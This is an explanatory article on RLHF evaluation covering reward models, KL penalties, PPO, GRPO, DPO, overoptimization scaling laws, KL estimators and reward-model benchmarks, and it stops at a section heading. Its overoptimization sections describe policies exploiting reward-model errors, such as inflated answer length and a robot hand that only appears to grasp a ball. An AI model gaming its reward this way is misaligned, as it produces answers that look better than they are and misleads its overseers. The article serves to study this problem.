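# Measuring quality and training speed in reward-model fine-tuning of language models

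## What is measured when a language model is trained against a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. The language model then generates new answers, and a training algorithm adjusts its weights so that the reward model scores them higher. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then applied it to text around 2019. It became widely known when OpenAI credited it for ChatGPT's behaviour. Developers report that it leads to better answers and faster or cheaper training runs.

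RLHF is needed because a language model fresh from pretraining only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training of the kind described here, answered in two sentences and stopped. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to most questions, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF uses those preferences to train the model.

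### From comparisons to a score

The standard pipeline goes back to InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 hired contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. This produced a starting model that could at least follow an instruction. For each of 33,000 prompts, a labeller then ranked four to nine answers, giving 6 to 36 preference pairs.

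A reward model is usually a copy of the starting model with a new last layer that outputs a single number. It can differ in size from the policy (the language model being trained). OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to train policies with up to 175 billion, partly because training was unstable for larger reward models.

What connects the number to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

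$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If the first answer scores 2.3 and the second scores 1.3, the gap is 1. Since $1/(1+e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, the reward model predicts that 73 labellers in 100 would pick the first answer. A gap of 0 corresponds to an even split, a gap of 2 to about 88% picking the first answer, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Developers train the reward model by adjusting its weights to reduce the average loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeller's choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the first answer and 1.31 if the labeller chose the second.

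The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point themselves, and they shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged 0. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the added amount can even differ from prompt to prompt without changing the predicted preferences or the policy that training should ideally reach. So a mean reward of 4.1 carries almost no information by itself. A reader can compare rewards between two checkpoints of one run if the same reward model scores both on the same prompts, but cannot meaningfully compare them between two papers.

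### The loop and its objective

The rest of the pipeline is a loop. The policy generates answers, called rollouts, to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores them, the algorithm updates the policy's weights, and the updated policy answers the next batch. InstructGPT's loop used 31,000 prompts without human labels. Because no labeller has to read the answers, the policy is trained on any errors the reward model makes in scoring them.

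The quantity that the loop tries to maximise has two terms:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The first term is the average proxy reward, "proxy" because the score stands in for what people would prefer. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point:

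$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

KL divergence can be estimated by sampling many answers from the current policy, calculating how many times more probable each one is now than it was at the start of training, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. If nothing has changed, the result is 0. If a prompt had only two possible answers and training moved their probabilities from 50/50 to 90/10, the result would be about 0.37. Real answers run to hundreds of tokens (the word fragments that a language model emits one at a time), and the logarithms add up along the answer, so the KL per answer is much larger than the KL per token.

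The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes the model for moving away from the starting model. Standard implementations subtract this penalty from the reward token by token. Suppose an answer scores 2.0, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the whole answer is twenty times as probable as it was under the starting model. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalties over all the tokens add up to about 0.3, leaving a total reward of about 1.7. A published reward curve may show the score before or after the penalty is subtracted, which affects how to interpret the curve.

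According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Too much training against an imperfect score leads to overoptimization, where proxy reward keeps rising while people's preference for the answers falls.

### PPO, GRPO, best-of-N and DPO

Several algorithms can turn scores or preferences into a better-scoring model, and they differ in what they leave for anyone to measure.

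Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, makes an answer's tokens more probable when the answer turns out better than a separate "value model" predicted, and less probable when it turns out worse. It also cuts off the update once a token's probability has changed by more than a set fraction since the answer was sampled. PPO must hold four models in memory at once: the policy, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value model (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*).

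Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If the scores are 1, 2, 2 and 3, it makes the last answer more likely and the first less likely, and leaves the middle two alone. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that introduced GRPO, notes in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that the value model is typically as large as the policy. Dropping it therefore saves considerable memory. Mathematical reasoning also improved in DeepSeek's first experiments with GRPO, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025).

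In best-of-N sampling, the model generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The model's weights don't change, so there is no training time to measure, but each reply requires 16 generations when N is 16.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues show that, under the Bradley-Terry assumption, this has the same optimal solution as the penalised objective above. Because a DPO run generates no rollouts and has no reward-model score to track, it has to be compared with PPO on the quality of the finished model and the total compute used.

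### Learned and rule-checked rewards

Everything so far assumes a learned reward, a score from a network fitted to preferences. For some tasks, a fixed test can provide the score instead, by checking whether the final number matches the known answer or whether the program passes its tests. Lambert and his co-workers named this variant "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in autumn 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 model made it popular. R1's last training stage used both kinds of reward, with rule-checked rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences.

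When the reward is whether the answer is correct, the average reward on fresh problems is the model's accuracy on that kind of problem. With a learned reward, the average only predicts what people would say about the answers, so researchers still need to collect human judgments. The distinction matters less for speed, since both variants generate answers and update weights in the same way, but timings taken with rule-checked rewards leave out the time spent running a reward model on every answer.

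### Five quantities for one chat assistant

In an example with invented figures, a small company fine-tunes a chat assistant to answer its customers. It has eight GPUs, 4,000 prompts, and 6,000 pairs of answers that paid labellers have compared. It trains the reward model on 5,500 of the pairs and sets the other 500 aside.

During training, the assistant's mean proxy reward climbs from 0.2 to 1.7. For two answers 1.5 apart, Bradley-Terry predicts that people prefer the higher-scoring one about 82% of the time, but this prediction relies on scores from the same reward model the assistant was trained to score well on. Those scores can easily influence other decisions too. Ouyang and colleagues used them to choose which version of their starting model to keep and which versions of two rival models to compare against. They also used them to pick the winner of a contest in which two authors each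 had an hour to write the best introductory prompt for plain GPT-3. This was generous to the baselines, but it also means that the reward score was no longer an independent measure of any of those models.

The company can separately check how well the reward model agrees with people before the loop starts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the practical benefits of learning the reward before the policy. Here the reward model picks the answer people preferred in 350 of the 500 pairs it has never seen, an accuracy of 70%. Guessing would give 50%, and 100% is not achievable because people disagree. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Its reward models matched the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. They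 therefore predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would have.

To learn whether the assistant improved, the company shows people 300 pairs of answers to new prompts, with one answer in each pair from before training and one from after. They prefer the new answer in 186 pairs. This 62% win rate measures the policy's quality, and it is well below the 82% that the scores suggested. Win rates depend on the opponent. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples. Win rates also depend on the judges and their instructions. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, point out that the people who evaluate a model may not be the people whose preferences trained it. OpenAI even changed its instructions, which put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness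 and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

Training speed measures how fast the hardware and software run. At each step, the assistant writes four answers to each of 100 prompts, at 300 tokens an answer, and the step takes 90 seconds. That is 120,000 tokens per step, or about 1,333 tokens per second in total and 167 per GPU. This throughput would stay the same even if a bug scrambled the reward model's scores.

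Total cost includes everything the company paid for. Three passes through the prompts took 120 steps, or three hours on eight GPUs, which is 24 GPU-hours. Five earlier runs with bad settings used another 120 GPU-hours, and fitting the reward model used 6, for a total of 150. People also spent 210 hours labelling the 6,000 initial pairs and the 300 pairs from the before-and-after test, at two minutes a comparison.

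The balance between these costs shifts with scale. Ouyang and colleagues put the reinforcement learning of their largest model at 60 petaflop/s-days (each a day's work at $10^{15}$ operations per second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning, mostly on rule-checked rewards, took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what pretraining its base model had used. Lambert reports that by 2026 a single experimental run in research on scaling these methods can use 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. He also mentions preference-data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million, more than open research groups could afford.

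For the chat assistant, labelling costs more than computing. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour and $15 per hour of labelling, the labels cost $3,150 and the computing costs $450. Doubling the speed of every policy run would save $216 of the $3,600 total.

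## Why can the reward rise while quality falls?

The invented chat assistant improved less than its reward scores predicted. With more training, a shortfall like this can become a decline in quality. This is called overoptimization, and it is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

### How training finds the reward model's errors

A reward model learns from some thousands of comparisons but has to score anything the policy might write, so it overrates some answers and underrates others. Many of these errors cancel out when averaged over the starting model's answers. During training they no longer cancel out, because the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the algorithm uses only the score, so each update makes both kinds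 of answer more common.

The simplest version of this appears in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the work that first measured the effect carefully. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus random noise, with quality and noise following independent bell curves. If an answer scores above average, the share of that advantage that is real is, on average,

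$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

When quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better than average. This explains why quality might rise less than the reward, but not why it would fall, since a higher score still means a better answer.

For quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to get worse as the policy moves away from the answers people labelled. Suppose, for example, that the labelled answers ran from 20 to 200 words, and people usually preferred the longer one because it was more complete. The reward model learns that longer is better, which is true within that range. The policy then learns to write 900 words about a shop's opening hours, and the reward model scores these answers higher still because it was never trained on labelled answers that long.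 Gao and colleagues saw this in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to prompts for which people would prefer short ones.

### The gold-reward experiment

Plotting quality against the amount of training requires human judgements at many checkpoints, and many at each one if the differences are small. To avoid this expense, Gao and his co-workers replaced the human judges with a "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-N, and scored the results with the gold model.

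Gold reward rose at first and later fell. To describe the curve, the team measured how far the policy had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. (KL values here are in nats, the unit that natural logarithms give.) They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and found that these two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

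$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constant $a$ sets how steeply quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Both values depend on the method and the reward model. The team chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data up to N = 1,000 and then checked it with a run up to N = 60,000, so at least that formula passed a test on new data.

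The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = a/2b$. For reinforcement learning, the peak is where the slope is zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b\log d - b = 0 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; d^{*} = e^{\,a/b-1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = b\,d^{*}$$

With the invented values $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when $d = e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. It falls back to zero when $\log d = a/b = 2.5$, or $d$ is about 12.2.

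| Distance $d$ | KL (nats) | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 |

This curve is quite flat near its peak. At a distance of 3, the policy already has 94% of the best possible gain with less than half the KL it has at the peak, so stopping somewhat early loses little of the gain. Developers can't locate the peak from the proxy reward, though. In the experiments, proxy reward eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$ and kept rising after gold reward began to fall, which is why developers watch other signals during a run. The formula's slope is infinite at $d = 0$, and Gao and his co-workers say the formula probably doesn't hold there.

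Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed with their size under reinforcement learning. Small changes in $b$ have large effects. In the invented example, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 4.5 to about 10.3 and raises the best gain from 1.8 to 3.1. Using a larger policy did not have these effects. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion one and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.

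### The KL penalty worked like stopping early

The KL penalty in the training objective is partly meant to prevent this. Gao and colleagues varied the size of the penalty and found no measurable improvement in the gold reward a policy reached at a given KL. Runs with a penalty followed the same curve but settled at an earlier point, so stopping training sooner would have had much the same effect. The penalty did raise the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

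This result comes from one setup, and the team warns that it could depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's limit on each update also slows the drift from the starting model, even when the explicit penalty is zero. They set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning experiments.

Collecting fresh labels during the run looks more promising, at least in theory. If developers split a run into $k$ equal stages and train a new reward model on the current policy's answers before each stage, the formula adds $b\,d\log k$ to the final gain. In the invented example, a single run to a distance of 12.2 gains nothing, while three stages of about 4.1 each gain about 1.8 apiece, or 5.4 in all. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same from stage to stage and that the distances add up, but Gao and his co-workers tested neither assumption. The benefit also can't keep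 growing indefinitely as stages are added, since the formula fails for very short stages.

### How much do more comparisons help?

More preference data should give a reward model with fewer errors to exploit. In the 2022 experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Above that number, more data led to higher gold reward. Training for one pass over four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same comparisons had no effect. The team could not find a simple formula for the effect of data.

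Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The derivation treats fine-tuning as a problem of selecting good answers, where the quality of every possible answer is drawn from the same bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A policy that may move only $K$ nats from its starting point can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect information about quality. The amount of comparison data imposes a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and carry no information about the rest, so the policy can do no better than choose the best of those $2M$. The quality of that best answer rises very slowly as answers are added, as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The lower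 of the two limits determines the gain.

The full version replaces $M$ with $pM$, where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Under this version, the budget $K$ should be about $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one makes overoptimization more likely.

On this account, preference data has steeply diminishing returns. The chat assistant's reward model learned from 5,500 pairs. If we ignore $p$, doubling that to 11,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 4%. At the company's rates, the extra labels would cost $2,750, more than six times what the company spent on computing.

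To test the formula, the three researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them, and had the gold model label the 300,000 pairs. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, then measured the highest gold reward achieved with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192.

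For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels and best-of-N selection, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. This is strong evidence that gains do not grow linearly with the amount of data. It is much weaker evidence for the square root in $\sqrt{\log M}$, because a curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the difference was not statistically significant. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better than $\log M$, and the differences were small but statistically significant.

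The fits got weaker when Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them. The square-root formula then explained between 94.7% and 96.3% of the variation, and for the smallest proxy plain $\log M$ did slightly better (95.4% against 95.1% with best-of-N). Real preference data looks more like these noisy labels, because labellers often disagree. The choice between the two formulas matters mostly for extrapolation. Under the square-root formula, going from 300,000 comparisons to 30 million would add about 59% of the improvement seen between 600 and 300,000, compared with about 74% under the plain logarithm.

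Two features of the design limit what the fits can establish. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000, and the benefit of more comparisons can't be separated from the benefit of more varied prompts. The largest $N$ also corresponds to a KL of only about 8 nats, which is less than $\log M$ for any dataset above roughly 3,000 comparisons. Taken literally, the formula would make $K$ the binding limit for most of the range unless $p$ is small.

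In these experiments, the researchers either picked the highest-scoring answer or reweighted a fixed pool of 8,192 answers by their proxy scores to approximate the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. They did not train a policy, and they leave that and human preferences to future work. PPO can generate answers that the starting model would almost never produce, and reward models are least reliable on those answers.

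### The same decline without a reward model

Quality also declines under DPO, even though it trains directly on the labelled pairs and has no separate reward model's score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with the ones in the dataset. As KL increased, win rates rose and then fell. Models with a loose constraint did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, and further training made them worse. The smallest model declined almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

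Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL. But a parabola in $d$, the shape Gao's team had found for best-of-N, fitted about equally well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for either exact formula.

With DPO, the reward can rise while quality falls because the labelled pairs constrain the policy so little. DPO's loss depends only on how the preferred and rejected answers compare with each other. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains one label preferring A to B, one preferring B to A, and none involving C. If the starting model gives A and B equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. This is true of a policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B, but also of one that writes C nearly every time and splits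 the remainder evenly. In a small artificial task run by the same team, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved probability onto sequences that were absent from the data, while the labelled sequences became less likely.

Length doesn't account for the whole effect. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the win rates attainable at each KL, but the decline remained and may have got worse.

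### When rare answers get enormous scores

Keeping KL small does not always prevent overoptimization, although the cases so far have involved a large KL. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for reward errors that are heavy-tailed. They write the proxy reward as true utility plus an error and consider how often the error is extremely large. In a light-tailed distribution, such as a bell curve, the chance of an extreme value drops at least exponentially fast as the value grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution it drops more slowly, so enormous values are rare but not vanishingly so.

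If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL from the starting model stays arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy almost always behaves like the starting model but very occasionally writes an answer with a huge score. For example, suppose the chance that an answer from the starting model scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that writes answers scoring above 1,000 in 0.5% of cases raises the average reward by at least about 5, with a KL of only about 0.07. A policy that writes answers scoring above a million in 0.0005% of cases also raises the average by at least about 5, with a KL of about 0.00015. Users would see essentially the starting model, with no gain in quality. If the reward were instead light-tailed, with a chance of $e^{-t}$ of exceeding $t$, the same two policies would each have a KL of about 5, because the starting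 model would write such high-scoring answers far less often.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the KL penalty makes true utility grow without limit if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound. They tested two open reward models, sampling up to 30,000 sequences for each test, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences also found none that would raise the reward much for little KL divergence. Using the best sequence it found 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by roughly 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of all possible sequences, so it can't rule out a few extreme ones.

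The theorem implies that light-tailed errors are harmless, yet Gao's team saw quality fall. Kwa and his co-workers think the reason is that errors are not independent of quality, as the theorem assumes. In their example, quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes large random errors on middling ones. These errors average out to zero, so the model is unbiased at every level of quality. But selecting for higher and higher scores eventually yields middling answers with large positive errors, because very high scores are more likely to come from those errors than from high quality. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones they tested. A developer can rule out the near-zero-KL failure by capping the reward, but a cap does not fix errors that depend on quality.

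### KL is an imperfect ruler

The KL values on the horizontal axis of all these curves are estimates from sampled answers, because computing KL exactly requires a sum over every answer the model could write. The estimator described earlier, which averages log-ratios over sampled answers, is often called K1. K3, an alternative that John Schulman proposed in 2020, averages $r - 1 - \log r$, where $r$ is the starting model's probability divided by the current policy's.

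K1 and K3 are both right on average, but they can disagree badly on one batch. In the earlier case, the probabilities of two answers move from 50/50 to 90/10, and the true KL is 0.37. K1 is 0.59 for the common answer and −1.61 for the rare one, while K3 is 0.14 and 2.39. A batch of ten samples has a 35% chance of containing only the common answer, in which case the K1 estimate is 0.59 and the K3 estimate is 0.14.

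K1 can give a negative total, which is impossible for a true KL. K3 is never negative, but its variance can be unbounded, according to Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. If the policy writes an answer that was 1,000 times as probable under the starting model, that one sample contributes 992. Their estimator instead considers every token the model could have written at each position, and they prove that it is unbiased and never noisier than K1. In a small comparison in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), another common choice, a squared estimator, was more accurate than K1 with few samples but less accurate with many, because it has a bias that more data can't remove.

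The estimator also affects training when it serves as the penalty. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested K1 and K3 on maths problems with rule-checked rewards, either subtracting the estimator from the reward or adding it to the loss. K1 in the reward was the only combination that pushed the policy in the correct direction on average, and training was stable. K1 in the loss has an average effect of zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy, and several runs became unstable. K3 in the reward led to collapse. K3 in the loss, which is GRPO's usual form, was stable even though it pushes the policy in a biased direction. Two papers can therefore report the same penalty coefficient for policies that were restrained quite differently.

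Even a perfect estimate of KL divergence would not show what changed in the policy's answers. Moving the probabilities of two answers from 50/50 to 90/10 gives a divergence of 0.37 nats, whether the answers are two ways of saying hello or a safe and a dangerous dose of a medicine. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can drift a long way in directions that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

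For that reason they advise against using KL to compare different methods. The usual formula for the KL of best-of-N is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which gives 1.8 nats for N = 16. To reach the 20 nats at which the invented reinforcement learning curve peaked, N would have to be about 1.3 billion. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, and also needed more KL before quality fell. The two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

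The formula is also only an upper limit on the KL, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If a model answers yes or no with equal probability, choosing the best of many samples can at most make one answer certain, which is a KL of 0.69. The formula gives 5.9 at N = 1,000 and keeps growing with N. It works well when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the N samples. With N = 16 and no answer more probable than one in a million, the error is below 0.0005. The formula is therefore fine for open-ended chat but can be badly wrong for one-word answers.

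### What a gold reward model can stand in for

A gold reward model can label 100,000 pairs consistently and score every checkpoint of every run, which no group of people could do at a reasonable price. It also defines quality within the experiment, so researchers know exactly how far a proxy is from that standard. This makes it well suited to general questions, such as whether an imperfect copy of a known target is enough to cause a decline, or whether larger reward models delay it.

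An experiment that measures quality with a gold model can't reveal the errors that human labellers make. Labellers sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and his co-workers cite a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without doing so. If the gold model learned to reward such appearances, the experiment counts them as quality. The proxy and gold models may also share errors. In Gao's 2022 work both came from the GPT-3 family, and wherever they overrate the same answers, exploiting the error looks like a real gain. Aouad's team used proxy and gold models from different developers, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

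Gao's team adds that its policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that its formulas may not hold for models that can.

The position of the peak doesn't carry over to other projects either, since $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model, its data and the training method, so the company with the chat assistant can't look up a safe KL in these papers. It could instead have people compare 300 pairs of answers at each of five checkpoints, which at two minutes a pair would take 50 hours and cost $750.

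## Can a reward model be judged before it is used for training?

Human comparisons at five checkpoints help the company decide when to stop a run, but by then it has already chosen a reward model. Many developers have several to choose from, either their own versions or ones they can download, and want to know which will produce the best policy before they pay for training. Reward-model benchmarks are meant to help them choose. A benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts and answers whose makers already know which answers are better. A reward model's accuracy is the share of items on which it ranks the better answer first. The company's 500 held-out pairs, on which its reward model was 70% accurate, were a small private benchmark.

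Benchmark scores predict fairly well how good a reward model will be at picking the best of several finished answers. They are much less predictive of how good a policy will be after reinforcement learning with that reward model, partly because benchmark accuracy ignores how far apart the reward model scores different answers. The size of those gaps affects how quickly the policy can learn.

### What the benchmarks contain

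RewardBench, which Lambert and his co-workers released in 2024, was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one better and one worse answer, and covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench draws on the same prompts but varies the style and length of the answers and adds subtle errors to some of them. A reward model that favors long or tidily formatted answers will do badly on RM-Bench when the plainer answer is correct.

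By 2025, good reward models were scoring close to 90% on the original RewardBench. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are questions that people had typed into a chatbot and that no earlier test had used. The answers come from 20 language models, apart from a few written by people. The team wanted this variety because it had found that reward models tend to favour text from the language model they were built from.

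| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | They contain factual errors, often deep in the text |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a checkable rule, such as "answer without the letter u" |
| Maths | 183 | They reach the wrong result |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that the model should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question |
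| Ties | 102 | They are incorrect, while several other answers are equally correct |

Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. If a reward model ranks the right answer above any single wrong one 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will rank the right answer above all three only 73% of the time. In practice the mistakes overlap, because a right answer with an unusually low score tends to lose to all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model prompted to act as a judge, averaged 79% on these five domains. When Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) split the same items into pairs in *R-Align*, the model scored 90%. The set-ups differed slightly, but the gap shows why accuracy at picking one answer from four isn't comparable with accuracy on pairs.

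The Ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. Its score depends first on whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and second on whether the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. Suppose "red" scores 2.0, "violet" scores 0.6 and "brown" scores 0.4, with the other rainbow colours between "red" and "violet". The reward model passes the first test and fails the second. A policy trained on these scores would gain 1.4 points by switching from "violet" to "red" and only 0.2 by switching from "brown" to "violet", so it would mostly learn to say "red".

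The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each Focus prompt. A company whose customers mainly ask about orders and opening hours has no reason to weight the prompts that way and would do better to look at the domain scores separately.

Malik and colleagues chose items with an objectively right answer because people's preferences vary. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that covers both preferences and correctness.

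Its human-preference half has 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 people. They come from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The most accurate judge in this half, a group of large language models voting together, matched people's choices 68.6% of the time. Athene-RM-70B, a purpose-built reward model, matched them 66.6% of the time. Neither figure is far below the rate at which InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another.

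The correctness half uses 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, science, maths, coding and instruction following. For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 answers, and an automatic check marked each answer right or wrong. Because all 32 answers come from the same language model, a reward model can't score well just by recognising the style of a stronger language model.

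These sets of 32 answers also give a best-of-K curve, which shows how often the answer the reward model scores highest out of K is correct, for every K from 1 to 32. If 20% of the answers to a prompt are correct, a perfect reward model would select a correct one 20% of the time at K = 1, 83% at K = 8 and almost always at K = 32. A flawed reward model's curve rises more slowly and can turn downwards, because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong answer that the model scores far too highly. Many reward models' curves turned downwards on the coding problems. The drop from a curve's highest point to its value at K = 32 is therefore a measure of overoptimization that requires no training.

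Frick and colleagues suggest that choosing from 32 answers moves a policy about as far as PPO would. That seems doubtful for long runs, because the usual formula gives a KL of only 2.5 nats for 32 answers, and the reinforcement learning runs in Gao's experiments went much further. A curve that is still rising at K = 32 could easily fall later in training.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

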